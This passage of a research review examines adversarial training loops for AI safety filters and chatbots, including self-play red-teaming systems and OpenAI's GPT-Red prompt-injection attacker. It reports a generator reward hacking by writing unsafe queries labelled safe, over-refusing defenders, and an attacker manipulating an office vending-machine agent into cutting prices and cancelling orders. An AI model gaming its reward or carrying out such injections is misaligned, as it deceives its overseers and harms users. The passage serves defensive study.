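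It looks risky to have the second classifier label the rewrites after it has already trained on them with their supposedly correct labels. The examples it still gets wrong will include some difficult ones, but also a disproportionate number with wrong labels, because those are hard to learn from the rest of the data. The quality score may not catch them, since a well-written rewrite can still have the wrong label. DuoGuard avoids the overlap between training and labeling by using the previous round's classifier, which has not seen the new rewrites.

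Yu and colleagues also change DPO. They argue that a single value of $\beta$ overtrains the generator on easy pairs and neglects hard ones, so their version, model-aware DPO, adjusts it during training:

$$\beta_M = \beta \cdot \frac{\sigma(\bar{R}_{\text{batch}})}{\sigma(\bar{R})}$$

$R$ is the quantity inside the outer $\sigma$ of the DPO loss, and it measures how clearly the generator already favours the preferred rewrite over the other one. $\bar{R}_{\text{batch}}$ is its average over the current batch after removing outliers, and $\bar{R}$ is a running average over earlier batches. $\beta$ is larger for batches where the generator favours the preferred rewrites more clearly than usual. The adjustment is fairly mild, because the ratio stays between one half and two as long as both averages are positive. All 16 pairs in a batch get the same adjustment, although Yu and colleagues describe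 it as adapting to each pair.

Their ablation, a comparison that removes parts of the system to measure what each contributes, gives these F1 scores on their own test set:

| Classifier trained on | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 63.8 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| Seeds and rewrites from the untrained generator | 77.4 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| Seeds and rewrites from a generator trained with plain DPO | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
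| Seeds and rewrites from a generator trained with model-aware DPO | 82.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

The second and fourth rows come close to isolating the effect of training the generator. Both use the same seeds and base models, and they differ mainly in whether the generator has learned from the classifier's mistakes. That training adds between 4 and 5.4 points. Rewriting with the untrained generator, which involves no feedback, provides between half and three quarters of the total improvement over the seeds.

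Plain DPO scores within a point of the full method at 4B and 8B, but at 1.7B it scores 10 points below the full method and nearly 5 points below the untrained generator, which is a reason for caution. Either feedback from a small classifier can make a generator much worse unless the training method compensates, or the 1.7B results vary a lot from run to run. Repeated runs with different random seeds would distinguish between these explanations.

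The test set is a further limitation. About 98% of its 51,745 examples come from the same generation and rewriting process as much of the seed data, so a generator that learns to write more rewrites in that style would help more on this test than on real traffic. The finished 8B model also beats the strict 8B version of Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba, on all the outside prompt benchmarks, but Yu and colleagues ran the ablation only on their own test. CHILLGuard therefore offers modest evidence that training the generator adds something beyond paraphrasing, on data similar to what the generator produces.

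### Rewarding the classifier's loss

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) obtained a much less favourable result in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They wanted a filter small enough to run quickly and cheaply. Their classifier has 300 million parameters and their generator has 7 billion.

Two methods used the classifier's loss to train the generator. The first ranked the training examples by loss and discarded the top 20%, on the assumption that many of these were mislabelled or otherwise anomalous. From the rest, it kept the examples with above-average loss, which the paper calls "hard but learnable", and fine-tuned the generator to imitate them. The second used the loss directly as a reward and trained the generator with GRPO. In both methods, the generator then wrote 10,000 new examples, and the classifier trained on those.

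The results on ToxicChat include F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which summarises performance over all possible thresholds.

| Classifier | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on cleaned existing data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus examples from the GRPO-trained generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus a second round of GRPO | 0.470 | 0.694 |

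Fine-tuning, which Ilin and colleagues describe as giving the greatest improvement, raised AUPR the most but lowered F1 by 11 points. This can happen when a classifier gets better at ranking inputs by risk but its threshold ends up in the wrong place, in which case a new threshold might recover the loss. A second round of GRPO made both measures worse than they were before any generated data was used, which a poor threshold can't explain. On the other three benchmarks, the fine-tuned generator raised F1 by 2 to 3.5 points, and Ilin and colleagues present the classifier trained with it as their final model. Despite the paper's title, its best classifier doesn't use the reinforcement learning step.

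The researchers found the cause by reading the generated examples. The prompt told the generator to write either a safe or an unsafe query, and that instruction determined the label. The surest way to make the classifier disagree with the label was to ignore the instruction. When asked for a safe query, the generator wrote an unsafe one, the classifier correctly flagged it, and the generator received a high reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The classifier then trained on the mislabelled examples.

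The two methods differ in how well they protect against this. Discarding the top 20% of examples by loss removes many that a label-flipping generator would produce, whereas the reward is highest for those same examples. DuoGuard tries to prevent the same problem by requiring a preferred rewrite to have a matching harmfulness rating.

Ilin and colleagues encountered two more problems with the reward. With less constrained reinforcement learning methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, the generator soon produced only repeated words and fragments of computer code. If the classifier had trained for fewer than three passes over the data, the generator could fool it with trivial examples that were no use for training it further.

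This ablation differs slightly from CHILLGuard's. It compares two forms of feedback from the classifier and shows that a trained attacker did no better than imitation of filtered hard examples, but it doesn't include an untrained generator. Elsewhere in the paper, a filter with no adversary did better than any of these versions. Keeping only the synthetic examples whose numerical representations were similar to those of real ToxicChat examples raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. The real examples came from ToxicChat's validation data, so the filter relied on data from the target benchmark. Even so, the result suggests that the synthetic data's lack of realism was a bigger problem than its lack of difficulty.

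When a detector looks for machine-written text, a generator can't flip an example's label by changing its meaning, because the label depends on where the text came from and not on its content. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained such a detector against a paraphrasing model whose reward was the probability the detector assigned to the paraphrase being human-written. The paraphraser can still produce bad text, but that text is always machine-written. A filter for harmful prompts has no equivalent guarantee, because changing a prompt's meaning can make it harmless.

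### Realism as the target

Adversarial feedback can also make synthetic data more realistic. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built filters for two internal JPMorgan Chase applications that had few recorded violations to learn from. One screens for attempts to override a financial search tool's instructions (prompt injection), and the other for off-topic questions to a customer service chatbot.

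The loop uses three language models with fixed weights. The generator writes unsafe queries from a description of the rule and some harmless real queries. The discriminator receives one real and one synthetic query, identifies the synthetic one and gives reasons. The optimiser reads a summary of these reasons and rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the signs that marked queries as synthetic and strengthen the features that made them hard to distinguish from real ones. The cycle ends when the optimiser predicts little further gain or the loop reaches its run limit. The generator then uses the final prompt to produce training data for the filter, a model with 1 billion parameters.

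The filter is not part of the loop, so its mistakes don't affect the data. Like DuoGuard, Fence uses one model's judgments to train another model's output, but Fence rewards data that looks real, whereas DuoGuard rewards data that is misclassified.

All the real queries are harmless and all the synthetic ones are unsafe, so the discriminator can tell them apart by harmfulness instead of realism. When Lakara and colleagues tried improving the discriminator's prompt along with the generator's, the discriminator gradually shifted from judging realism to judging safety, so they kept it frozen. Even a frozen discriminator may flag a query as synthetic because it is an attack, which rewards the optimiser for toning the attack down. A generator whose queries always passed as real might be producing harmless queries labelled as unsafe.

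For the ablation, Lakara and colleagues trained the same filter on data from a single pass of the generator, with no discriminator feedback, and kept the size and mix of the data the same. The test sets contain only real queries with human labels. Macro F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

| Filter | Macro F1, single pass | Macro F1, full loop | Accuracy, single pass | Accuracy, full loop |
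|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Off-topic | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

For prompt injection, the gain in accuracy is about 17 of 581 test queries, which is probably more than chance. The off-topic gain looks larger in macro F1, but it started from a very low score. Of the 200 off-topic test queries, 154 are safe, so a filter that let everything through would have an accuracy of 0.77 and a macro F1 of about 0.44. The filter trained on single-pass data had about the same macro F1 as that. The filter trained with the full loop caught some off-topic questions, but it also raised so many false alarms that its accuracy was no better than having no filter.

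## Self-play between attacking and defending language models

A filter only has to choose a label, whereas a chatbot has to write a reply. The chatbot can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. If it is trained only to avoid the first mistake, it can get a perfect score by refusing everything. A loop that trains a chatbot as the defender therefore has to reward useful replies as well as safe ones, so the attacker can win by getting either a harmful reply or a refusal of a harmless request.

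Most of the systems below use self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself or opponents that train at the same time.

### Moves and rewards

An exchange usually starts with a seed prompt. The attacker rewrites it without changing its intent, so that a harmful request looks innocent or an innocent one looks suspicious. The defender sees only the rewrite and replies to it, and a judge model scores the result.

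Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a system of this kind called Self-RedTeam. Their judge, a classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its reply and another for refusing or answering correctly. If both amounts are 1, the main cases work out as follows:

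| Attacker's prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful reply | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker's reward from the exchange is the negative of the defender's. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything gets an average reward of 1, while one that always tells the two kinds apart averages 2.

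The attacker also earns a bonus when its rewrite keeps the seed's intent. Without this bonus, it could win by turning harmless seeds into harmful prompts and vice versa, as Ilin and colleagues' generator did. Both players earn a smaller bonus for following a format in which they reason privately before writing the text that the opponent sees.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, one model, with a single set of weights, acts as both attacker and defender under different instructions. At each training step, the model writes a batch of attacks, replies to them, and learns from both roles in the same update. Liu and colleagues standardise rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for learning from two opposing signals. Half of the seed prompts go to the defender unchanged, so it keeps training on plain requests.

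They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The ablation for the largest, Qwen2.5 14B, shows the gains and losses from self-play. WildJailbreak is a benchmark of disguised harmful and harmless prompts, and they also took the seeds from its plain prompts. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over GPT-4o's on ordinary instructions.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval win rate |
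|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play makes the defender considerably more resistant to attacks than training it alone does. It also nearly halves the win rate on ordinary instructions, and mixing in ordinary conversations to fix this loses 10 points of the safety gain. The version without private reasoning looks like the best compromise here, but the same version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered only 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

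The defender-only model seems to have trained on the unrewritten seed prompts. If so, the comparison shows that rewritten prompts help, but not whether the attacker also has to learn.

Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of "up to 95%". This figure appears to come from plain harmful requests, where the Llama model's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Attackers that adapt to the defender's replies remained a serious problem, and one that plans over several turns still succeeded against the 14B model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

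When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, out of 35 in a published classification. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. The same attack keeps working on a fixed defender, but a defender that is also training soon learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another. The attacker trained against a fixed defender also preserved the seed's intent less often, so some of its high success rate probably came from changing the question.

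### What the safety theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. A reply scores −1 if it is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe, and a plain refusal scores 0. The attacker $a$ chooses prompts $x$ to lower the average of the score $r$, and the defender $d$ chooses replies $y$ to raise it:

$$\min_{a} \max_{d} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim a,\; y \sim d(x)}[r(x, y)]$$

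According to the theorem, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that some prompt drew an unsafe reply. An attacker could send that prompt every time and force the average score down to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. The defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, but at an equilibrium neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

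The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models sample their replies at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt for which refusal is the best reply, so the score is 0. On some other prompt, the defender gives a perfect answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half, which also averages 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving on a prompt the attacker never sends. The two are therefore in equilibrium even though the defender is unsafe half the time on that prompt.

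Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. They use a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. At this equilibrium the defender never gives an unsafe reply, because refusing would always score higher. This closes the gap in the theory, but the defender trains only on prompts that the attacker or the dataset supplies.

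Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say so. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, and a defender that refused everything would satisfy the conclusions of both theorems. DuoGuard's theorem does address convergence, but under conditions far from those of its experiments.

### Separate attackers and defenders

Sharing weights between the roles can make them interfere with each other. Let $g_A$ be the change in the weights that would most improve the attacker, and $g_D$ the one that would most improve the defender. A shared model moves in the direction $g_A + g_D$, and for a small step the attacker's objective changes in proportion to

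$$g_A \cdot (g_A + g_D) = \|g_A\|^2 + g_A \cdot g_D$$

If the two directions oppose each other strongly enough, the second term outweighs the first and the step makes the attacker worse. Wen and colleagues say that shared weights inevitably cause such conflicts, but "inevitably" seems too strong, since the two roles have different instructions and a large network can behave differently under each. Their ablation has no version that differs only in whether the roles share weights, so it doesn't show how much the conflict matters.

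*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues more simply that the attacker and defender should be separate models, because a model that can write good attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender.

In MAGIC, the attacker and the defender are separate models. The defender trains while the attacker is frozen, and then they switch. Ordinary chat models often refuse to write attacks, so the attacker first learns from 8,800 published examples of disguised harmful prompts and 20,000 disguised harmless prompts. Another model has added the reasoning behind each rewrite to the harmful examples.

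With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the defender, MAGIC cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. The model still answered 96.8% of the harmless prompts. The same classifier supplied the training reward and judged this test, so the results may overstate how well MAGIC works. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the strongest adaptive attack still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75%.

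MAGIC's ablation counts against the claim that a learning attacker produces a safer defender. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker after its warm-up, attack success on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, lower than with the full method. Continuing to train the attacker did help the defender stay useful. With the full method, the defender answered 94.5% of the harmless prompts in another benchmark, XSTest, compared with 81.2% when the attacker was frozen, and its win rate on ordinary instructions was about 10 points higher.

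AdvGame, built by Paulus and colleagues, updates both models in the same step and gives the attacker a different goal. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good way to decline. AdvGame instead requires the attacker to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. On a harmful seed, the defender should deflect the request by offering safe, related information, and the attacker is rewarded if the defender complies. On a harmless seed, the defender should comply, and the attacker tries to make it deflect.

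AdvGame trains both the attacker and the defender on preferences with DPO. The attacker writes two prompts from each seed, and the defender writes two replies to each prompt. A judge model picks the better reply to each prompt, then compares the two prompts by the replies they received. A prompt that changes the seed's meaning can never rank above one that preserves it.

The models that write the attacks and replies are running averages of the attacker's and defender's recent weights, which makes the training data change more smoothly. These are attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-4o as the judge:

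| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| … with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| … with a judge that scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| … without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

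Keeping the attacker fixed does less damage than either of the other two changes. It makes almost no difference on HarmBench but doubles the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. Much of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam therefore seems to come from how it judges replies and generates data. Paulus and colleagues describe the GRPO version as the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it changes both the weight sharing and the attacker's goal, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

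On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model then answered only 69.9% of the disguised harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues describe AdvGame's loss of compliance as slight, which fits the Qwen model (94.4%) but not Llama. When they trained the same Llama model with Self-RedTeam, it answered 72.8%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6%. The judges and training runs differed, so comparisons between these papers need a lot of caution.

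### Forgetting and cycling

In all three systems, the defender trains mainly against the current attacker or a recent version of it. The defender may therefore forget how to resist attacks it no longer sees, which a single attack success rate can't show.

In an invented example, three styles of attack each succeed 60% of the time at first. In every round, the attacker uses the style that works best, and training the defender reduces that style's success rate to 5%. The defender also forgets some of what it learned earlier, so the success rate of every other style rises by 30 percentage points, up to a maximum of 60%.

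| After round | Style the defender trained on | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| 5 | 2 | 35% | 5% | 60% |

The defender after round 5 is exactly as vulnerable as it was after round 2, even though each round cuts the current attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. The attacker can also forget how to write style 1 while the defender resists it. If the defender's resistance then fades, the loop no longer finds that weakness, but an outside attacker could still use it.

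Testing saved attackers against saved defenders from different rounds would reveal the cycle. In the example, the attacker from round 2 succeeds 5% of the time against the defender it trained, but 60% of the time against the defender from round 4.

Wen and colleagues ran this kind of cross-test on MAGIC with 320 harmful prompts. The attacker improved early in training, the defender caught up, and the results then leveled off. They interpret this as an equilibrium, though an attacker that had stopped producing new kinds of attack would lead to a similar plateau.

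One remedy is to keep old attacks in the training data. If the defender in the example trained on every style seen so far, all three styles would be down to 5% after round 3, provided the model could learn them all at once. Another is to keep past checkpoints as opponents, which takes more computation but produces fresh attacks in the older styles. A developer can also train against a population of different opponents, so that no single strategy beats all of them.

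AdvGame's averaged weights give only weak protection of this kind. Paulus and colleagues set the decay rate at 0.95, which usually means that each step keeps 95% of the old average. A past version's contribution would then halve about every 14 steps, in a run of up to 1,000 steps.

### GPT-Red and its population of defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published system of this kind. It is an attacking model that focuses mainly on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that another model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The defender is an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task for its user, and it should finish that task while ignoring the planted instructions.

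Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, give the training loop in seven steps:

1. Sample a task, with its conversation and files, and choose a defender.
2. Choose where the attacker may insert text or other content, and give it a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. Let the attacker draft an attack, test drafts on the defender and submit a final version. The loop discards the defender's responses to the drafts.
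4. Check that the attack is valid, and give it a reward of 0 if it isn't.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue from that point.
6. Score the attacker on whether it reached its goal, and the defender on whether it completed the original task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The task reward serves the same purpose as the refusal penalty in the earlier systems, because a defender that stops working whenever something looks suspicious gets no reward for the unfinished task.

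The validity checks in step 4 keep the attacks realistic. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own settings. Language models and code reject attacks that break these limits, and some tasks also restrict an attack's length or format. In the tasks about harmful requests, the checks also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change to it.

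Wallace and colleagues inspected the checks and describe them as highly effective, but they give no error rate. They also mention that attackers often exploited ambiguous cases in the direct-injection tasks, where the planted text comes in through the chat. In one example, the attacker made a harmless request, but any natural reply would fail the automatic check. Training on an example like this teaches the defender to pass the check, which has little to do with security.

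In controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues used a smaller defender on direct injections. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to block one approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. They call this pattern healthy, but the cycle in the invented example would also produce it.

The cross-test, which ran attackers from different points in training against earlier and later defenders, is therefore more informative. Early attackers were weak, and later ones were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender. This is good evidence that the attacker gained skills without losing old ones, at least on this type of task. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and was more likely to repeat itself, although the paper gives no figures for this comparison.

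They also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks without testing them, the second was a frozen model that could test drafts on the defender, and the third was a model trained through self-play. The defender that faced the trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. This is clearer evidence for training the attacker than MAGIC's ablation.

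A single defender was not enough to keep the attacks varied. In preliminary runs, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was training too. This differs from the experience of Liu and colleagues, whose attacker stayed fairly diverse against one learning defender, though their runs were much shorter. (The causes of narrowing have their own section below.)

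Wallace and colleagues responded by training the attacker against many defenders, including some highly resistant to particular kinds of attack. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker does better if it first probes its opponent for weaknesses. To test this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that succeeded against one on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each opponent. The experiment didn't include an attacker trained against a single defender, so it doesn't show how much training against many increased the variety of attacks.

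The four systems differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to credit any one choice for their results:

| System | Weights | Updates | Opponents in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | Both roles in one step | The current model |
| MAGIC | Separate | In turns | The current opponent, frozen for each turn |
| AdvGame | Separate | Both models in one step | Averages of recent weights |
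| GPT-Red | Separate | Both sides in each iteration | Many defenders, including earlier GPT models |

The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

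OpenAI also tested GPT-Red outside simulation, against an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, before using it to generate prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect. Because GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's training partners, its own training was closer to training against a strong frozen attacker. The feedback continues across generations of models, as OpenAI plans to train future attackers against the more robust models that result.

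Its robustness depends heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Stored attacks from GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Competition scenarios for indirect prompt injection | GPT-Red, which could test drafts on GPT-5.6 | Attack success below 4% |
| Human attacks from the same competition | Stored human attacks | Resisted all of them, after a person corrected one grading error |
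| Direct prompt injection | GPT-Red | Attack success of about 0.05% |

The held-out tests are deliberately hard. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by their average success against a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the held-out attacks, which shows that the training carries over to unfamiliar cases, but many still succeeded. Some of the failures come from wrong labels and ambiguous tasks, so a perfect score may not be possible.

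In the competition scenarios, GPT-5.6 faced the full attacking system without the deployed product's additional safeguards, which should make the test harder than ordinary use. But the attacking model had also written GPT-5.6's training attacks. The attacker's success rate of below 4% shows strong resistance to a familiar attacker in new settings, and an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often. The human attacks provide some reassurance, although people wrote them for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

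The comparison with earlier models doesn't isolate GPT-Red's contribution either. OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-5.6 differs from the earlier models in many other ways. OpenAI reports that the training left the model's normal capabilities intact and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

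The developer made all of these measurements itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers an August update to the model's system card, OpenAI's own safety report. The updated card gives higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content than for direct ones. OpenAI also says in the card that expert humans and external testers looked for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards, a broader exercise than testing for prompt injection.

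The process depended on a great deal of human work, although no person had to approve each attack before it entered training. People designed the environments, chose the attacker's goals, decided what the attacker could change and looked through samples of its attacks.

OpenAI has continued to use automated attackers. Its safety overview for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, describes new rounds of testing with its "latest internal red-teaming attackers". OpenAI also checks that Astra still resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing, which directly tests for forgetting.

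## Testing whether the feedback itself causes the gain

A detector that scores higher after several rounds of a closed loop has usually also trained for longer and on more, and more varied, examples. Each of these can raise the score even if the generator gets no information about the detector's errors. DuoGuard's first-round gains, for instance, came before its generator had trained against the classifier. To show that the feedback caused a gain, a developer has to compare the loop with versions that are identical except that they lack the feedback.

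### Why a rising score isn't enough

Success against the current opponent is the least reliable evidence, because the opponent keeps changing. Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs met this problem long before language models. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) simulated two populations that play rock–paper–scissors against each other. In one run, the strategies returned to where they had started about every 40 generations, cycling like the three attack styles in the previous section. They call graphs of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" as a sign of progress.

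Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish between progress against current, past, and new opponents. They write that no experiment up to that time had shown lasting progress against new opponents. Most often, the competitors repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies.

The MAGIC and GPT-Red evaluations included tests of saved attackers against saved defenders. Such tests measure progress against past opponents but not against new ones, because every opponent comes from the same loop. The results can also be ambiguous. Of the 22 published grids of such tests that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed little or none, and ten had a patchwork pattern that could come from either irregular cycling or random drift.

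An outside test set avoids scoring against an opponent that keeps changing, but with reinforcement learning even an outside score can rise for reasons unrelated to the feedback. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The Llama and OLMo2 model families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

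One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gain to a detail of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing tendencies, or to the model's general strength, and the review treats the question as open. Whichever is right, a model like this could score higher on an old public benchmark after training in a feedback loop, even if it learned nothing from the detector's verdicts.

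The outcome also depends on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so a control run that starts from a different checkpoint is a poor test of whether the feedback caused the gain.

### The controls a loop needs

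| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same detector, trained further on the old data with an equal or larger budget | Longer training |
| The same detector, trained on fresh data from a frozen generator | More data and wider coverage |
| A generator trained on random or shuffled verdicts | Side effects of training the generator |
| An external test set, with scores for each type of input | Familiarity with the generator's style, or losses hidden by an average |
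| Several runs of every version | Luck |

Let $A_0$ be the detector's accuracy at the shared starting point, and let $A_{\text{static}}$, $A_{\text{frozen}}$ and $A_{\text{loop}}$ be its accuracy after more training on old data, on fresh data from a frozen generator, and in the full loop. The total gain then splits into three parts:

$$A_{\text{loop}} - A_0 = (A_{\text{static}} - A_0) + (A_{\text{frozen}} - A_{\text{static}}) + (A_{\text{loop}} - A_{\text{frozen}})$$

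Only the last part is evidence for feedback, and only if the budgets are comparable. Many papers report just the left side.

Repeated runs matter because the gain from the feedback itself is often small. If scores from repeated runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A version with no real advantage would then lead by 1.7 points or more about one time in five. Averaging five runs of each version cuts this to less than one time in 25. A larger test set wouldn't reduce the variation between runs, only the error from the choice of test examples.

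### Data that people wrote to fool a model

Some of the best-controlled evidence on this question comes from studies in which people, rather than a generator, wrote the examples. In adversarial data collection, writers see a model's predictions as they work and try to make it fail. Other people then check at least some of the labels, so wrong labels are less of a problem in these studies than in an automatic loop.

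*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned paid workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages with or without a model to fool. Workers with a model, either BERT or ELECTRA, earned a bonus for each question that fooled it. For each model, the researchers then built three training sets with the same number of questions about each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model, the second was a random sample of all the questions the same workers wrote while trying to fool it, and the third contained questions written without a model. The researchers trained ten times on each set.

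The adversarial data helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, a third model, scored between 6 and 10 points higher on three of them after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On 12 datasets from outside the study, the result mostly went the other way. Ordinary questions gave BERT significantly better scores on nine of them. These are its exact-match scores, the percentage of answers identical to the reference, on four of those nine:

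| Outside dataset | Questions that fooled BERT | Random sample of attempts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 |
| HotpotQA | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| TriviaQA | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 |

The successful attacks were worse training data than a random sample of attempts by the same workers. This resembles SESG's result from training only on a filter's mistakes. The workers had also moved towards questions that were hard for the model. In the development set of questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary set. Wrong answers may have contributed too, because validators checked only about 20% of the questions, and a question with a wrong reference answer easily counts as fooling the model. Adding the original 23,100 training questions to each set reduced the damage.

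The study also shows how misleading a single training run can be. Across repeated training runs on the questions that had fooled it, BERT's score on the ordinary questions had a standard deviation of 10 points. For RoBERTa, trained on the same questions, the standard deviation was 1.5 points.

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and the benefits of feedback might take longer to appear. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this over 20 rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. One group worked with no model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, and at least three other workers checked every label.

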